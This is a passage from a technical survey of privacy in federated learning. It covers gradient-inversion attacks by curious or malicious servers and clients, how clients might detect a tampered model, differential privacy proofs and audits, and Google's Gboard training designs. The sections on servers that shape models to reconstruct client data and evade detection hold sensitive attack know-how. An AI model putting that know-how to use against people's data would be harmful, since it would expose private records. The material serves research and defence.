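The comparison puts the two older active attacks at a disadvantage because they need inputs that are never negative. Boenisch and colleagues assumed such inputs, but Gong and colleagues used inputs centred on zero, so the network's ReLU units discard about half of the signal. The averages can also mislead. If the server recovers a third of a batch at 100 dB and the rest at a useless 12 dB, the average is still about 41 dB, so the last figure in the table doesn't mean that all 256 pictures were recognisable. For networks with two suitable layers of 1,024 units, Gong and colleagues calculate that the server can separate over 80% of a batch of 384. In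 their test with ten clients behind secure aggregation and 640 pictures in total, the reconstructions averaged 51.9 dB.

### Records that nobody can judge by eye

A reconstructed photograph can be checked by eye, but a reconstructed row of census figures may look plausible and still be a blend of two people. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu et al., 2026) presents an attack that lets the server identify which reconstructions are real. The server observes the same client over several rounds and changes the model between them. A single record always leaves a trace in the same direction, while the direction of a blend changes because each record's share varies from round to round. Under the paper's assumptions, a blend passes this test with probability zero.

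In one test, a client trained on all 2,048 of its census records in every round. The attack recovered every record, including each person's income, in 11 rounds and certified them all as correct in the 12th. The same group's earlier method, from *Cutting Through Privacy*, needed 20 rounds even with its most favourable setting. After four rounds, it had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records but also produced about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

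Local training weakens both the attack and its certificate. With FedAvg and 1,024 records, the server recovered between 25% and 84% of them after 30 rounds, depending on the batch size and number of passes. In one setting it accepted 182 false records alongside 804 real ones. The attack also needs a client that returns with the same data round after round, such as a hospital rather than a phone that joins one round in a thousand.

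### Watching and interfering in one experiment

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, tested a server that interferes and one that only watches, using the same method, network and data, in September 2026. In their method, the server finds a unit that responds to only one example, recovers that example by division, works out its label, and subtracts its contribution from the gradient. Some units that responded to two examples then have only one left, which the server recovers next. Before each subtraction, the server checks that the candidate would have produced the observed gradient, because subtracting a wrong one would corrupt all later recoveries.

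The table shows the percentage of a batch that the server recovered exactly from a single FedSGD update. The interfering server also had one batch of similar data.

| Data | Watching, batch of 64 | Watching, 128 | Watching, 256 | Interfering, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour pictures, 10 categories | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 | 99.9 |
| Small colour pictures, 100 categories | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.7 | 99.9 |
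| Handwritten letters and digits | 67.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| Smartphone motion records | 100.0 | 47.5 | 11.5 | 100.0 |

For ImageNet photographs, a server that only watched recovered 94.7% of a batch of 128 but only 11.9% of a batch of 300. A server that interfered recovered 98% of the batch of 300, without using any similar data.

The passive attack can work on batches this large because pictures resemble one another, so many units respond to nearly all of them or to almost none. Units that fired at random for half of the examples would almost never isolate one. The units that rarely respond pick out unusual pictures, and the chain of recoveries starts with those. In one batch of 256, the server recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 pictures in five successive passes and then could recover no more. People whose data look least like everyone else's therefore lose their privacy first, even when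 the server changes nothing.

These figures come from a network with only two layers and 1,000 units in the first. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe the passive target as an honestly trained network, but their tests use fresh random weights, so the results apply to the first round of training and may not hold later. Within those limits, interference matters mostly for large batches. When a client sends the gradient of 64 examples from such a network, the server can recover nearly all of them whether or not it interferes. With convolutional first layers or several local steps, passive attacks are much weaker, and interference probably gives the server a larger advantage.

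### When the server sets the rules

Even an honest server has to start from some architecture and initial weights, which its operator usually picks. *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, from November 2026, uses this freedom in a setting where clients fine-tune an image model with LoRA. LoRA updates normally give the server too little information to tell where each part of a picture belongs. The server openly has the clients train extra position-encoding components in every layer, and the gradients of these components supply the missing information.

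The change improved reconstructions from 15.8 to 25.9 dB for one small colour picture per update, and from 11.7 to 19.5 dB for faces of 128 by 128 pixels. The gain was still large at a batch of four (12.1 to 21.0 dB), but most of it disappeared at 16 and above. With 16 pictures and several local steps, the server reached only about 13 dB.

The researchers still classify this server as honest-but-curious, partly because its model is useful to the clients. They say a malicious server would give clients a bad model to get at their data, whereas this server's model performs slightly better than the standard one, with 85.0% accuracy instead of 84.4% at recognising car models and 97.8% instead of 97.7% on the small pictures.

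The accuracy figures show that clients lose no task performance, but not that the server is honest, because a model can perform well and still be designed to expose their data. Most clients would surely feel cheated if they had agreed to the design without knowing that the server chose it to help reconstruct their data.

The server's motive may matter less to the risk than it seems. An engineer with no interest in anyone's data might choose the same components to improve accuracy, and the updates would leak just as much to anyone who read them later. Clients who checked the model against the agreed architecture would find nothing wrong, because the two would match. It is therefore sensible to measure leakage on the exact model that clients will train, rather than on a standard model, and to repeat the measurement whenever the design changes.

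### Clients that interfere

A malicious client is in a weaker position than a malicious server. It can't choose the model that others receive and can only influence the shared model through its own update. With ten equally weighted clients, its update counts for a tenth, so it has to send a change ten times as large as the one it wants to cause. With hundreds of clients, the change has to be hundreds of times as large, and a server that clips updates will remove most of it. Any change to the shared model also reaches every client, so the attacker can't single out one victim.

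In Nasr and colleagues' tests, participants that interfered gained only three to five points at membership inference. Groups of a few hospitals are more exposed, because each member has more influence. Secure aggregation protects clients from the server by hiding their individual updates, but this also makes it harder for the server to notice an outsized update and protect clients from each other.

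### Would anyone notice?

The main argument for assuming an honest-but-curious server is that cheating leaves evidence, because a server that tampers with the model has to send the client the altered version. Carletti and colleagues examined four recent attacks, some of which were claimed to be stealthy, and report that clients can detect them without any change to the training protocol. They check for weights that would be statistically very unlikely in a normal model, and for odd behaviour of the loss and gradients when the client trains. *Hear No Evil* (2025) adds that a client that detects the problem early can avoid the computation of training as well as the leak.

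Claims that an attack is stealthy have a poor record. Boenisch and colleagues called their changes inconspicuous, but Carletti and colleagues write that in convolutional networks the changes leave atypical patterns that clients can easily detect. One group proposed a formal measure of stealth, but later work found that it missed some older, cruder attacks. This record covers only attacks that have been published and studied, though. An attacker who knows the checks can design around them, and Diana and colleagues point out that their server could choose weights with a realistic distribution.

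The counterargument is that ordinary clients don't inspect the model they receive. Diana and colleagues assume that clients apply whatever parameters arrive, and Gong and colleagues reason that clients depend on the server for the model and can't see its internal workings. To run Carletti and colleagues' checks, a client needs to know the architecture, analyse both the model and its own update, and keep the model it trained in the last round it joined. The extra storage is small, but a phone joining for the first time has no earlier model to compare with, and one that joined months ago has an outdated one. The phone's owner can't run the checks by hand, so the app has to, and the company that writes the app often also runs the server.

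The attacker could also be one person rather than the company as a whole. Boenisch and colleagues consider a rogue employee, and Gong and colleagues consider an intruder who briefly gets hold of the server's state. A firm's reputation and legal duties do little to restrain such people, especially if they attack only a few users, and only once.

A handful of hospitals or banks can reasonably assume that the server is honest-but-curious if each site checks the model before it sends an update. The sites can also compare the copies they received, which would expose a server that sends one of them a special version. Without such checks they can only trust the server, and they take part in every round, as the attack on census records requires.

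For a service on millions of phones, it is safer to assume that the server may be malicious. Inspection by clients is not enough in that setting, so protection has to come from limits on what the operator can do, such as servers whose software outsiders can audit, or from noise that each phone adds to its own update, which protects the user whatever model the server sends.

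## Which observer differential privacy protects against

Noise gives a lasting privacy guarantee only if there is a proof that enough was added. Differential privacy (DP) provides such proofs, but each one covers an observer with a particular view of the training. A model can therefore have a strong guarantee against its users and none against the server that trained it.

### The formal definition

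The definition given earlier compares what a procedure $M$ outputs on two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one person's data. Proofs about training usually use a slightly looser version, $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, which adds a term $\delta$ to the bound:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The extra term is a small allowance for rare outputs that break the $\varepsilon$ bound, often 0.00001. Usually one of the two datasets contains one more record than the other. Some proofs instead replace one record with another, which requires twice as much noise because the two records can change the model in opposite directions. In federated learning, a "record" can also mean all the data one client holds, in which case the guarantee hides whether the client took part.

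Under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, a membership test's true-positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 3,000, so the guarantee alone doesn't rule out an attack that identifies 99% of members and wrongly flags only one non-member in 3,000.

For an observer who sees 100 successive models, the output of $M$ is all 100 of them.

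### DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes ordinary training so that no record can affect a step by more than a fixed amount, then adds enough noise to hide an effect of that size. Each step works as follows:

1. **Sample.** Each of the $n$ records enters the batch $B$ with probability $q$, independently of the others.
2. **Clip.** The software computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch and shortens any that is longer than a limit $C$. With $C = 1$, the gradient $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$, while $(0.3, 0.4)$ stays as it is.
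3. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients, then adds an independent random number to every entry of the sum. These numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $sC$, where $s$ is the noise multiplier.
4. **Update.** It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size $qn$ and takes an ordinary training step.

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{qn}\left(\sum_{i \in B} \text{clip}(g_i, C) + \mathcal{N}(0, s^2C^2 I)\right)$$

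Clipping bounds gradient norms for any loss function and any parameters, so a doctored model doesn't break the differential privacy guarantee as long as whoever clips the gradients and adds the noise does so honestly.

Dividing the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size can also reveal whether a record was in the dataset. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that many proofs cover the noisy sum, whereas the software uses the noisy average. Suppose every step uses the whole dataset, which has either 100 or 101 records. Dividing by 101 instead of 100 makes the noise about 1% smaller. An observer who knows everyone else's gradients can subtract them and measure the size of the noise. With a million parameters, this measurement is accurate to about 0.07%, so the observer can easily tell whether the extra record was there.

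Wang and colleagues audited four published training methods, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library, and found more leakage than the usual proof allows. They tested on small datasets because thorough audits take a lot of computation. The problem arises because the proof assumes that the number of records is secret. If the operator publishes that number and the guarantee compares only datasets of equal size, dividing by it reveals nothing.

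### The observer in the standard proof

The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes a worst-case observer who sees every intermediate model and knows almost everything else. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) compares this observer with a more practical one, who sees only the noisy average in each round, as an eavesdropper on federated training might. The worst-case observer also knows the sum of all the clipped gradients except the target's, and subtracts it to leave either noise alone or noise plus the target's clipped gradient. Along the direction of that gradient, in units of $C$, the result comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ and a mean of 0 if the target's gradient is absent or 1 if it is present. The observer has to decide between these two cases, and gets a fresh measurement in every round that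 uses the record.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) makes it easy to add up the privacy loss over these rounds. It measures how different two output distributions $P$ and $Q$ are by their Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\,\log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

and a procedure satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if this is at most $\rho\alpha$ for every $\alpha > 1$. For two normal distributions with standard deviation $s$ and means one unit apart, the divergence is $\alpha/(2s^2)$, so one round costs $\rho = 1/(2s^2)$. Costs add up, so if every record takes part in every round, $T$ rounds cost

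$$\rho = \frac{T}{2s^2}$$

A bound of $\rho\alpha$ implies $\varepsilon = \rho\alpha + \ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha - 1)$, and the best choice of $\alpha$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

The table shows the result for a noise multiplier of 10 and $\delta = 0.00001$.

| Rounds | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20.2 |

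Random sampling reduces the privacy loss roughly in proportion to $q^2$, because a record is absent from most batches, but only if the observer doesn't know which batches contained the record. A federated server that picks the clients knows which rounds each client joined, so a guarantee against that server must include the full privacy loss from each of those rounds. A phone that joins three of 1,000 rounds has a privacy loss of 0.015, or $\varepsilon$ of about 0.85, while a hospital that joins all of them has the privacy loss in the table's last row.

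Ertan and van Dijk add that most software doesn't sample records independently but shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches. This gives a weaker guarantee, yet operators often report the $\varepsilon$ for independent sampling. For one pass over the data in 1,000 shuffled batches, they prove that if the noise multiplier is below about 0.27, the worst-case observer can guess whether a record was in the data with false-positive and false-negative rates both at 28% or less. With a million batches, the threshold falls only to 0.19. They found that even these minimum noise levels noticeably reduce accuracy, and they attribute this conflict between privacy and accuracy to how much the observer is assumed to know, not to the training method.

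### Turning an attack into a lower bound

A proof gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and the true value may be smaller. Auditing gives a lower limit, using an attack. The auditor trains many models with a planted record, called a canary, and many without it, then runs a membership attack on each. Under differential privacy, the attack's success rates must satisfy

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

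where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose the attack flags 200 of 1,000 models trained with the canary and 10 of 1,000 trained without it. The rates are 20% and 1%, so $\varepsilon$ seems to be at least $\ln 20$, or 3.0. But these are estimates from a limited number of runs. The 95% confidence intervals allow a true-positive rate as low as 17.6% and a false-positive rate as high as 1.8%, which supports only about 2.3.

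Even a perfect attack on those 2,000 models could not prove an $\varepsilon$ above 5.6, because zero false alarms in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.37%. Many auditors therefore fit a smooth curve to the error rates and extrapolate. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that this can inflate the estimated $\varepsilon$ and isn't always formally correct.

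If the lower limit exceeds the claimed $\varepsilon$, the proof or the software is wrong. If it is far below $\varepsilon$, either the actual guarantee is stronger than the proven one or the attack was weak, and the audit alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Does hiding the intermediate models help?

People who download a finished model never see the versions before it, a setting called the hidden-state model. The standard proof assumes they see those versions.

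Hiding the earlier models can help because the noise added in later steps also masks data used in earlier ones. Suppose a record takes part only in the first of 100 steps, and its gradient shifts the model by one unit. If the other records' gradients don't depend on the current parameters, the shift stays at one unit while every step adds more noise. With a noise multiplier of 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 10 after the first step and 100 after the last, so $\rho$ falls from 0.005 to 0.00005. A record that takes part in the last step gets no extra protection from this.

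In real training, the gradients do depend on the parameters, so a small shift might grow. It can't grow if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth and the learning rate is not too high, because a gradient step then never moves two models further apart, as *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* explains. Feldman and colleagues proved in 2018 that for such losses, over one pass through the data, later steps improve the privacy of records used earlier. Altschuler and Talwar showed in 2022 that if the parameters also stay within a bounded region, the total privacy loss eventually stops growing, however long training continues. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares such results. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the provable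 privacy loss approaches its ceiling exponentially fast.

Neural network losses are not convex. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) proved that no such improvement holds for all losses by constructing one for which it fails. At each step, the gradient of this loss decodes from the current parameters a running total of the evidence that the target record is present, adds the evidence from the latest step, and encodes the new total in the next model. The final model therefore contains all the evidence that an observer of every step would have collected, and Annamalai's audit of the final model matched the theoretical limit exactly. Nobody would train on this loss in practice, but a proof of the improvement for neural networks has to rely on some property that rules this loss out.

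Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) tested ordinary networks in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Earlier audits of final models had planted a mislabelled picture and checked the model's loss on it, which gave results far below the theoretical limit. Cebere and colleagues instead planted the largest gradient that clipping allows in a single parameter, then checked how far that parameter had moved by the end of training.

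When Cebere and colleagues planted this gradient at all 250 steps, the result matched the theoretical limit, so hiding the intermediate models didn't help. This is because after $T$ steps the planted gradients have moved the parameter by $T$ units, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{T}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{T}/s$, the same as an observer of every step would get by combining its $T$ measurements. Real gradients hardly interfere, because a large network spreads them over many parameters. For a network with only 68 parameters, the researchers had to simulate training first to find a parameter that the real data hardly moved.

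When Cebere and colleagues planted the gradient at only every fifth or twenty-fifth step, the measured privacy loss fell below the theoretical limit. They then also designed the loss function so that one gradient planted at the start would influence all later steps as strongly as possible. When the batch was large relative to the noise, this attack reached the limit, as Annamalai's did. When the batch was small, hiding the intermediate models helped, but the privacy loss levelled off above zero, whereas it can fade away for convex losses. Cebere and colleagues note that deletion methods that rely on further noisy training therefore can't completely erase a record from a neural network.

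Changing the training method can also make a proof work. In *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) train several auxiliary models without noise on separate parts of the data, and add noise only when combining them into the model the operator publishes. They prove that the privacy loss approaches a constant even for neural networks, but the proof covers only observers who see just the published model. The operator's own staff could read the auxiliary models, which have no protection.

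An operator that releases several versions of a model loses part of the privacy gained by keeping intermediate models hidden. For least squares, a simple convex problem, *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) derives separate privacy losses for releasing the last model, several models, or their average. In federated learning, this benefit hardly applies to participants, because the server sends out the current model in every round.

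### What audits find for each observer

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) classifies audits of DP-SGD by what the observer sees and what the auditor may insert. The table shows where audits have come close to the theoretical limit.

| Observer sees | Auditor plants one record | Auditor plants gradients | Auditor chooses the whole dataset |
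|---|---|---|---|
| Every intermediate model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the final model | No, except for simple logistic regression | Only if planted at every step | Yes |

The observer in the lower left cell is most like someone who downloads a model, and that cell has the widest gap between the proven limit on leakage and the leakage that attacks achieve.

Most of these audits require training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical for federated learning. One-run audits plant many canaries in a single training run and test for all of them. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improved these audits for an observer who sees every noisy gradient. For each canary, the new audit adds up the part of every noisy gradient that points in the canary's direction. It then fits one normal distribution to the totals for canaries used in training and another to the totals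 for those left out, and calculates $\varepsilon$ from the distance between the two. Earlier methods reduced each total to a yes-or-no guess about whether the canary was used. For a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 8 on small colour images, the new audit showed that the true value is at least about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. The proof therefore overstates the risk from this observer only slightly, if at all.

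Differential privacy protects against an observer who knows everyone else's data, whereas a one-run audit simulates an observer with only partial knowledge. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) identifies this as a built-in weakness of one-run audits. Suppose a procedure reports only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. An observer who knows every bit but one can work out the last with certainty, so the procedure has no differential privacy. A one-run auditor doesn't know any of the bits it planted, so it can guess each of them correctly only half the time.

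In August 2026, Modi and colleagues studied the gap for observers who see only the final model and can plant only ordinary training examples, and tried to widen it. Their method regularly scores every training example, for instance by the size of its gradient, and drops the five highest-scoring examples in each category after every pass over the data. Each score depends only on the example and the current model, which is already private, so the proof gives the same $\varepsilon$ as for ordinary DP-SGD.

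The next table shows the $\varepsilon$ measured with three kinds of planted picture, when the proven guarantee was $\varepsilon = 10$. Each result comes from 400 models. Test accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

| Planted picture | Colour pictures, DP-SGD | Colour pictures, with filter | Digits, DP-SGD | Digits, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
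| Real picture with a wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Designed to differ from the rest of the data | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

A measured $\varepsilon$ of zero means that these attacks failed, and Modi and colleagues don't call it a guarantee. They also defeated their own filter by planting 500 gradients of size 1 in one direction and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, which cancelled out. The filter removed the first group, which exposed the second, and the measured $\varepsilon$ rose from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures are for hundreds of planted gradients together, so they don't contradict the guarantee of 10 for a single record. Attempts to get the same effect with pictures failed because the researchers couldn't control the size of each picture's gradient.

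As Modi and colleagues point out, an operator can often rule out planted gradients by computing all gradients itself and keeping intermediate models private. A federated operator can do neither, because clients compute the updates and receive the new models. Someone whose data are in a federated system should therefore rely on the $\varepsilon$ proven for an observer who sees every round, rather than on the low figures in the table.

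### Where the noise is added

A differential privacy guarantee protects only against observers who see the data after the noise is added. In the example below, 100 clients each send an update clipped to length 1, and noise with a multiplier of 10 has to hide any one client's contribution.

| Who adds the noise | Whom the guarantee covers | Noise in the average update |
|---|---|---|
| Each client, in full (local) | Everyone else, including the server and eavesdroppers | 1.0 |
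| Each client, one share (distributed, with secure aggregation) | A server that sees only sums, and everyone who sees the models | 0.1 |
| The server (central) | Other clients and users of the model, but not the server | 0.1 |

With local noise, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 before it sends anything. The noise from 100 clients is independent, so the sum has a noise standard deviation of 100, and the average has 1.0. With central noise, the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 once, to the sum, which leaves 0.1 in the average. The ratio between the two is the square root of the number of participants, as in peer-to-peer networks, so with 10,000 clients local noise leaves 100 times as much noise in the average.

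*Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses local noise to protect against both a curious server and an eavesdropper. For example, when a manufacturer runs the server, client sites might want to hide unusually high failure rates from it. The guarantee protects individual records at each site but doesn't hide whether the site takes part. It is much weaker for a pattern shared by many of a site's records, since under pure differential privacy ($\delta = 0$) the bound for a group of $k$ records is $k\varepsilon$.

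Anonymity can strengthen the privacy that local noise provides. *IntraShuffler* (2026) sends the noisy updates through an intermediary that shuffles them, so the server can't tell which client sent which update. If the intermediary colludes with the server, each client's own noise still protects it.

Distributed noise gives the accuracy of central noise without a trusted server. If each of 100 clients adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total noise has a standard deviation of 10. One client's noise would protect its update poorly, so the method needs secure aggregation to hide the individual updates.

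The total noise also depends on the other clients adding their shares. If 40 of them drop out, or collude with the server and reveal their noise, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 7.7, and the privacy loss per round rises from 0.005 to 0.0083. Clients can prepare for this by adding somewhat larger shares. Secure aggregation also works with whole numbers, so clients have to round their updates and use noise suited to whole numbers, which complicates the privacy proof.

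Central noise is the simplest option, but clients have to trust the server to add it and not to keep the raw updates. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) proposes trusted hardware on the server and checks by the clients in case the operator doesn't follow the protocol. A client that adds all the noise it needs to its own update doesn't have to trust anyone.

Differential privacy greatly reduces accuracy, even with central noise. For a standard dataset of small colour images, Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy of about 60% at $\varepsilon \approx 1$ and a little over 80% at $\varepsilon \approx 8$, compared with more than 99% without privacy. In the NIST test on soybeans, the setting that stopped the attacks also ruined the model. Adding clients helps a great deal, because the sum of the useful updates grows while central or distributed noise stays the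 same size.

### Noise that partly cancels across rounds

An operator protecting against an observer who sees every version of the model can gain accuracy by choosing the noise for all rounds together. DP-SGD adds independent noise in each round, so after 100 rounds the noise accumulated in the model has ten times the standard deviation of a single round's noise. If each round's noise instead cancels part of the previous round's, less noise accumulates.

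Suppose the noise in round $t$ is

$$z_t - \tfrac{1}{2} z_{t-1}$$

where the $z_t$ are independent with standard deviation 1. Half of every earlier noise cancels, so after 100 rounds the total has a standard deviation of 5.1 instead of 10.

The observer may know this rule and can use it to undo part of the noise. It sees $g_1 + z_1$ in round 1 and $g_2 + z_2 - \frac{1}{2}z_1$ in round 2. Adding half of the first to the second gives $g_2 + \frac{1}{2}g_1 + z_2$. The first gradient therefore appears at full strength in round 1, half strength in round 2, a quarter in round 3, and so on. Together, these appearances reveal as much as a single gradient 1.155 times as large, so the operator has to make all the noise 1.155 times as large. The accumulated noise is then 5.9, still well below the 10 of DP-SGD at the same $\varepsilon$.

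This calculation assumes that each client takes part in only one round. If a client joins all 100 rounds, the effects of its updates add up, and the noise has to be almost twice as large. This raises the accumulated noise to 10.1, which eliminates the gain. Correlated noise therefore works better for phones that rarely join than for hospitals that join every round, and operators often require a minimum number of rounds before a client can join again.

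The general version is the matrix factorization mechanism, in which a matrix sets how much of the noise from each earlier round is reused in each new round. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) describes DP-SGD as the special case in which noise is uncorrelated across rounds, which has the least noise in each round and the most accumulated noise. According to *Beyond Square Roots* (2026), the approach comes partly from research on continual counting, the problem of repeatedly publishing a running total without exposing anyone. Bellet and colleagues' method for peer-to-peer networks uses the same kind of matrices.

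DP-FTRL, which Kairouz and colleagues proposed in 2021, brought this idea to federated learning. Its privacy guarantee doesn't rely on random sampling. That matters for phones, which take part when they are charging and online, so the operator can't guarantee that they were picked at random.

The main drawback is memory use, because each stored noise vector has one number per model parameter. An operator that wants to cancel noise from the last 50 rounds may have to store 50 such vectors. *DP-λCGD* (2026) correlates each round's noise only with that of the previous round, as in the example, and needs essentially no more memory than DP-SGD. In its tests, it was more accurate than DP-SGD and competitive with methods that use noise from much earlier rounds. *Beyond Square Roots* extends the method to several earlier rounds, since cancelling recently added noise is most likely to help the model.

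## How Google's keyboard training changed what its operator can see

Gboard, Google's keyboard app, suggests and corrects words with language models that Google trains on what people type. For years the text itself stayed on the phones (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022, *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*). In September 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presented a system in which phones upload the training data, encrypted so that only published programs inside trusted hardware can read it. Google sees much less than before as long as the hardware works, but could see much more if it fails.

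### The old design: phones compute updates

In the old design, a phone could join a round while it was charging and on an unmetered network. Each round needed at least 6,500 phones. Every phone trained the current model on its owner's text, clipped its update and sent it to Google's server. The server summed the updates, then added noise with a multiplier of 7, which DP-FTRL correlated across rounds. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) reports more than twenty models trained this way, most with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

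Because the server added the noise, the privacy guarantee didn't protect against the server itself. Secure aggregation would have let the server see only sums of updates, but by 2023 only two of the models used it, partly because it made training notably slower. Daly and colleagues write that Google's old system also used secure aggregation with distributed noise, which needs less trust in the server.

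Without secure aggregation, an honest-but-curious server could have learned from one phone's update which vocabulary words its owner had typed. Gboard's models had separate embedding tables for input and output words, so the changed rows of the input table would have corresponded to those words. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but nobody outside the company could check what ran on the server, including whether it added the noise. According to Daly and colleagues, a phone's owner could, with substantial effort, inspect the app to see whether it used secure aggregation.

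### What the old guarantees were worth

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that the first Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee was a Spanish one from February 2022, with a zCDP of 0.81. The table below covers some of the next-word models that Xu and colleagues deployed. The last column uses the conversion from the previous section with $\delta = 0.00001$.

| Model | Rounds | Most rounds one phone joined | zCDP | $\varepsilon$ |
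|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | 9.1 |
| US English, secure aggregation | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | 4.4 |
| Spanish (Spain), secure aggregation | 1,750 | 4 | 0.52 | 5.4 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 11.1 |

All these models used the same noise multiplier and the same minimum number of phones per round. The figures differ mainly because of how often one phone could return. A timer in the app kept a phone from rejoining for two to six days, depending on the model. Brazil had an estimated 16.6 million eligible phones, so the same phone rarely took part again. Portugal had about 830,000, and a phone there could return after 54 rounds. People who use a less common language therefore got a weaker guarantee.

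### The new design: phones upload encrypted text

Trusted hardware can run a program without letting the computer's owner read the program's memory. Google uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which isolate a whole virtual machine from the physical machine that hosts it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a report containing a cryptographic hash of the running software. The report is signed with a key inside the chip, which the manufacturer certifies.

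Google first used this approach to count things. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, announced it for finding words missing from the keyboard. Training now works in five steps:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full text of the training program and the fingerprints of the software that will run it.
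2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs inside trusted hardware. The phone checks that the key service's software and the policy are both in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties the data to that policy, and uploads it once.
4. Days later, Google starts the program. The key service compares the program's attestation with the policy and hands over the decryption keys only if they match.
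5. The program trains the model, dividing the work among other protected machines whose attestations it checks, and releases only noisy results.

The public log prevents Google from showing one policy to auditors and another to selected phones. Anyone can read the programs and rebuild the software from its source code to confirm the fingerprints. But the key service checks only that the program is the listed one, not whether it protects privacy, which is the job of whoever wrote it. The example policy in Daly and colleagues' paper makes the program stop if its zCDP would exceed 0.58. A policy without such a limit would also pass the phone's check on the log, so the protection depends on someone reading what Google publishes. It also depends on the phone's own software, which Google writes, performing the checks.

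The key service erases its keys after a set time. With 30-day keys, six days of collecting data leave 24 days for training. Google controls the clock but gains little from setting it wrongly. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the clock is far behind, the keys have already expired when phones receive them, and if it is far ahead, they aren't valid yet. Phones refuse to upload in both cases. Outsiders still can't verify that the service erases keys on time.

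The change affects each party differently:

| Party | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Google, as operator | Each phone's update, or only sums with secure aggregation | Encrypted uploads, which of them enter each round, noisy models |
| A participating phone | The current noisy model in each round it joins | The models that Google installs on it |
| An outside auditor | The app on a phone, with effort | Also the key service, the training program and its noise |
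| The chip maker | Nothing | Nothing, as long as it doesn't help Google forge attestations |

Cheu and colleagues state that their design assumes the last condition. If it holds and the hardware works, the differential privacy guarantee now also applies to what Google can see.

Because the data now leaves the phones, this is no longer federated learning by the usual definition. In 2024, Google researchers proposed a new definition based on whether people control their data and the programs that may use it, rather than on where the computation happens.

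### More phones, less noise

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese model, using 6,500 phones per round for 3,000 rounds. Over the 38 days of training in the old system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one. In the new system, phones only have to prepare and encrypt an upload. Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The 3,000 rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so each contributing phone took part about 2.3 times on average in the old system and 1.1 times in the new one.

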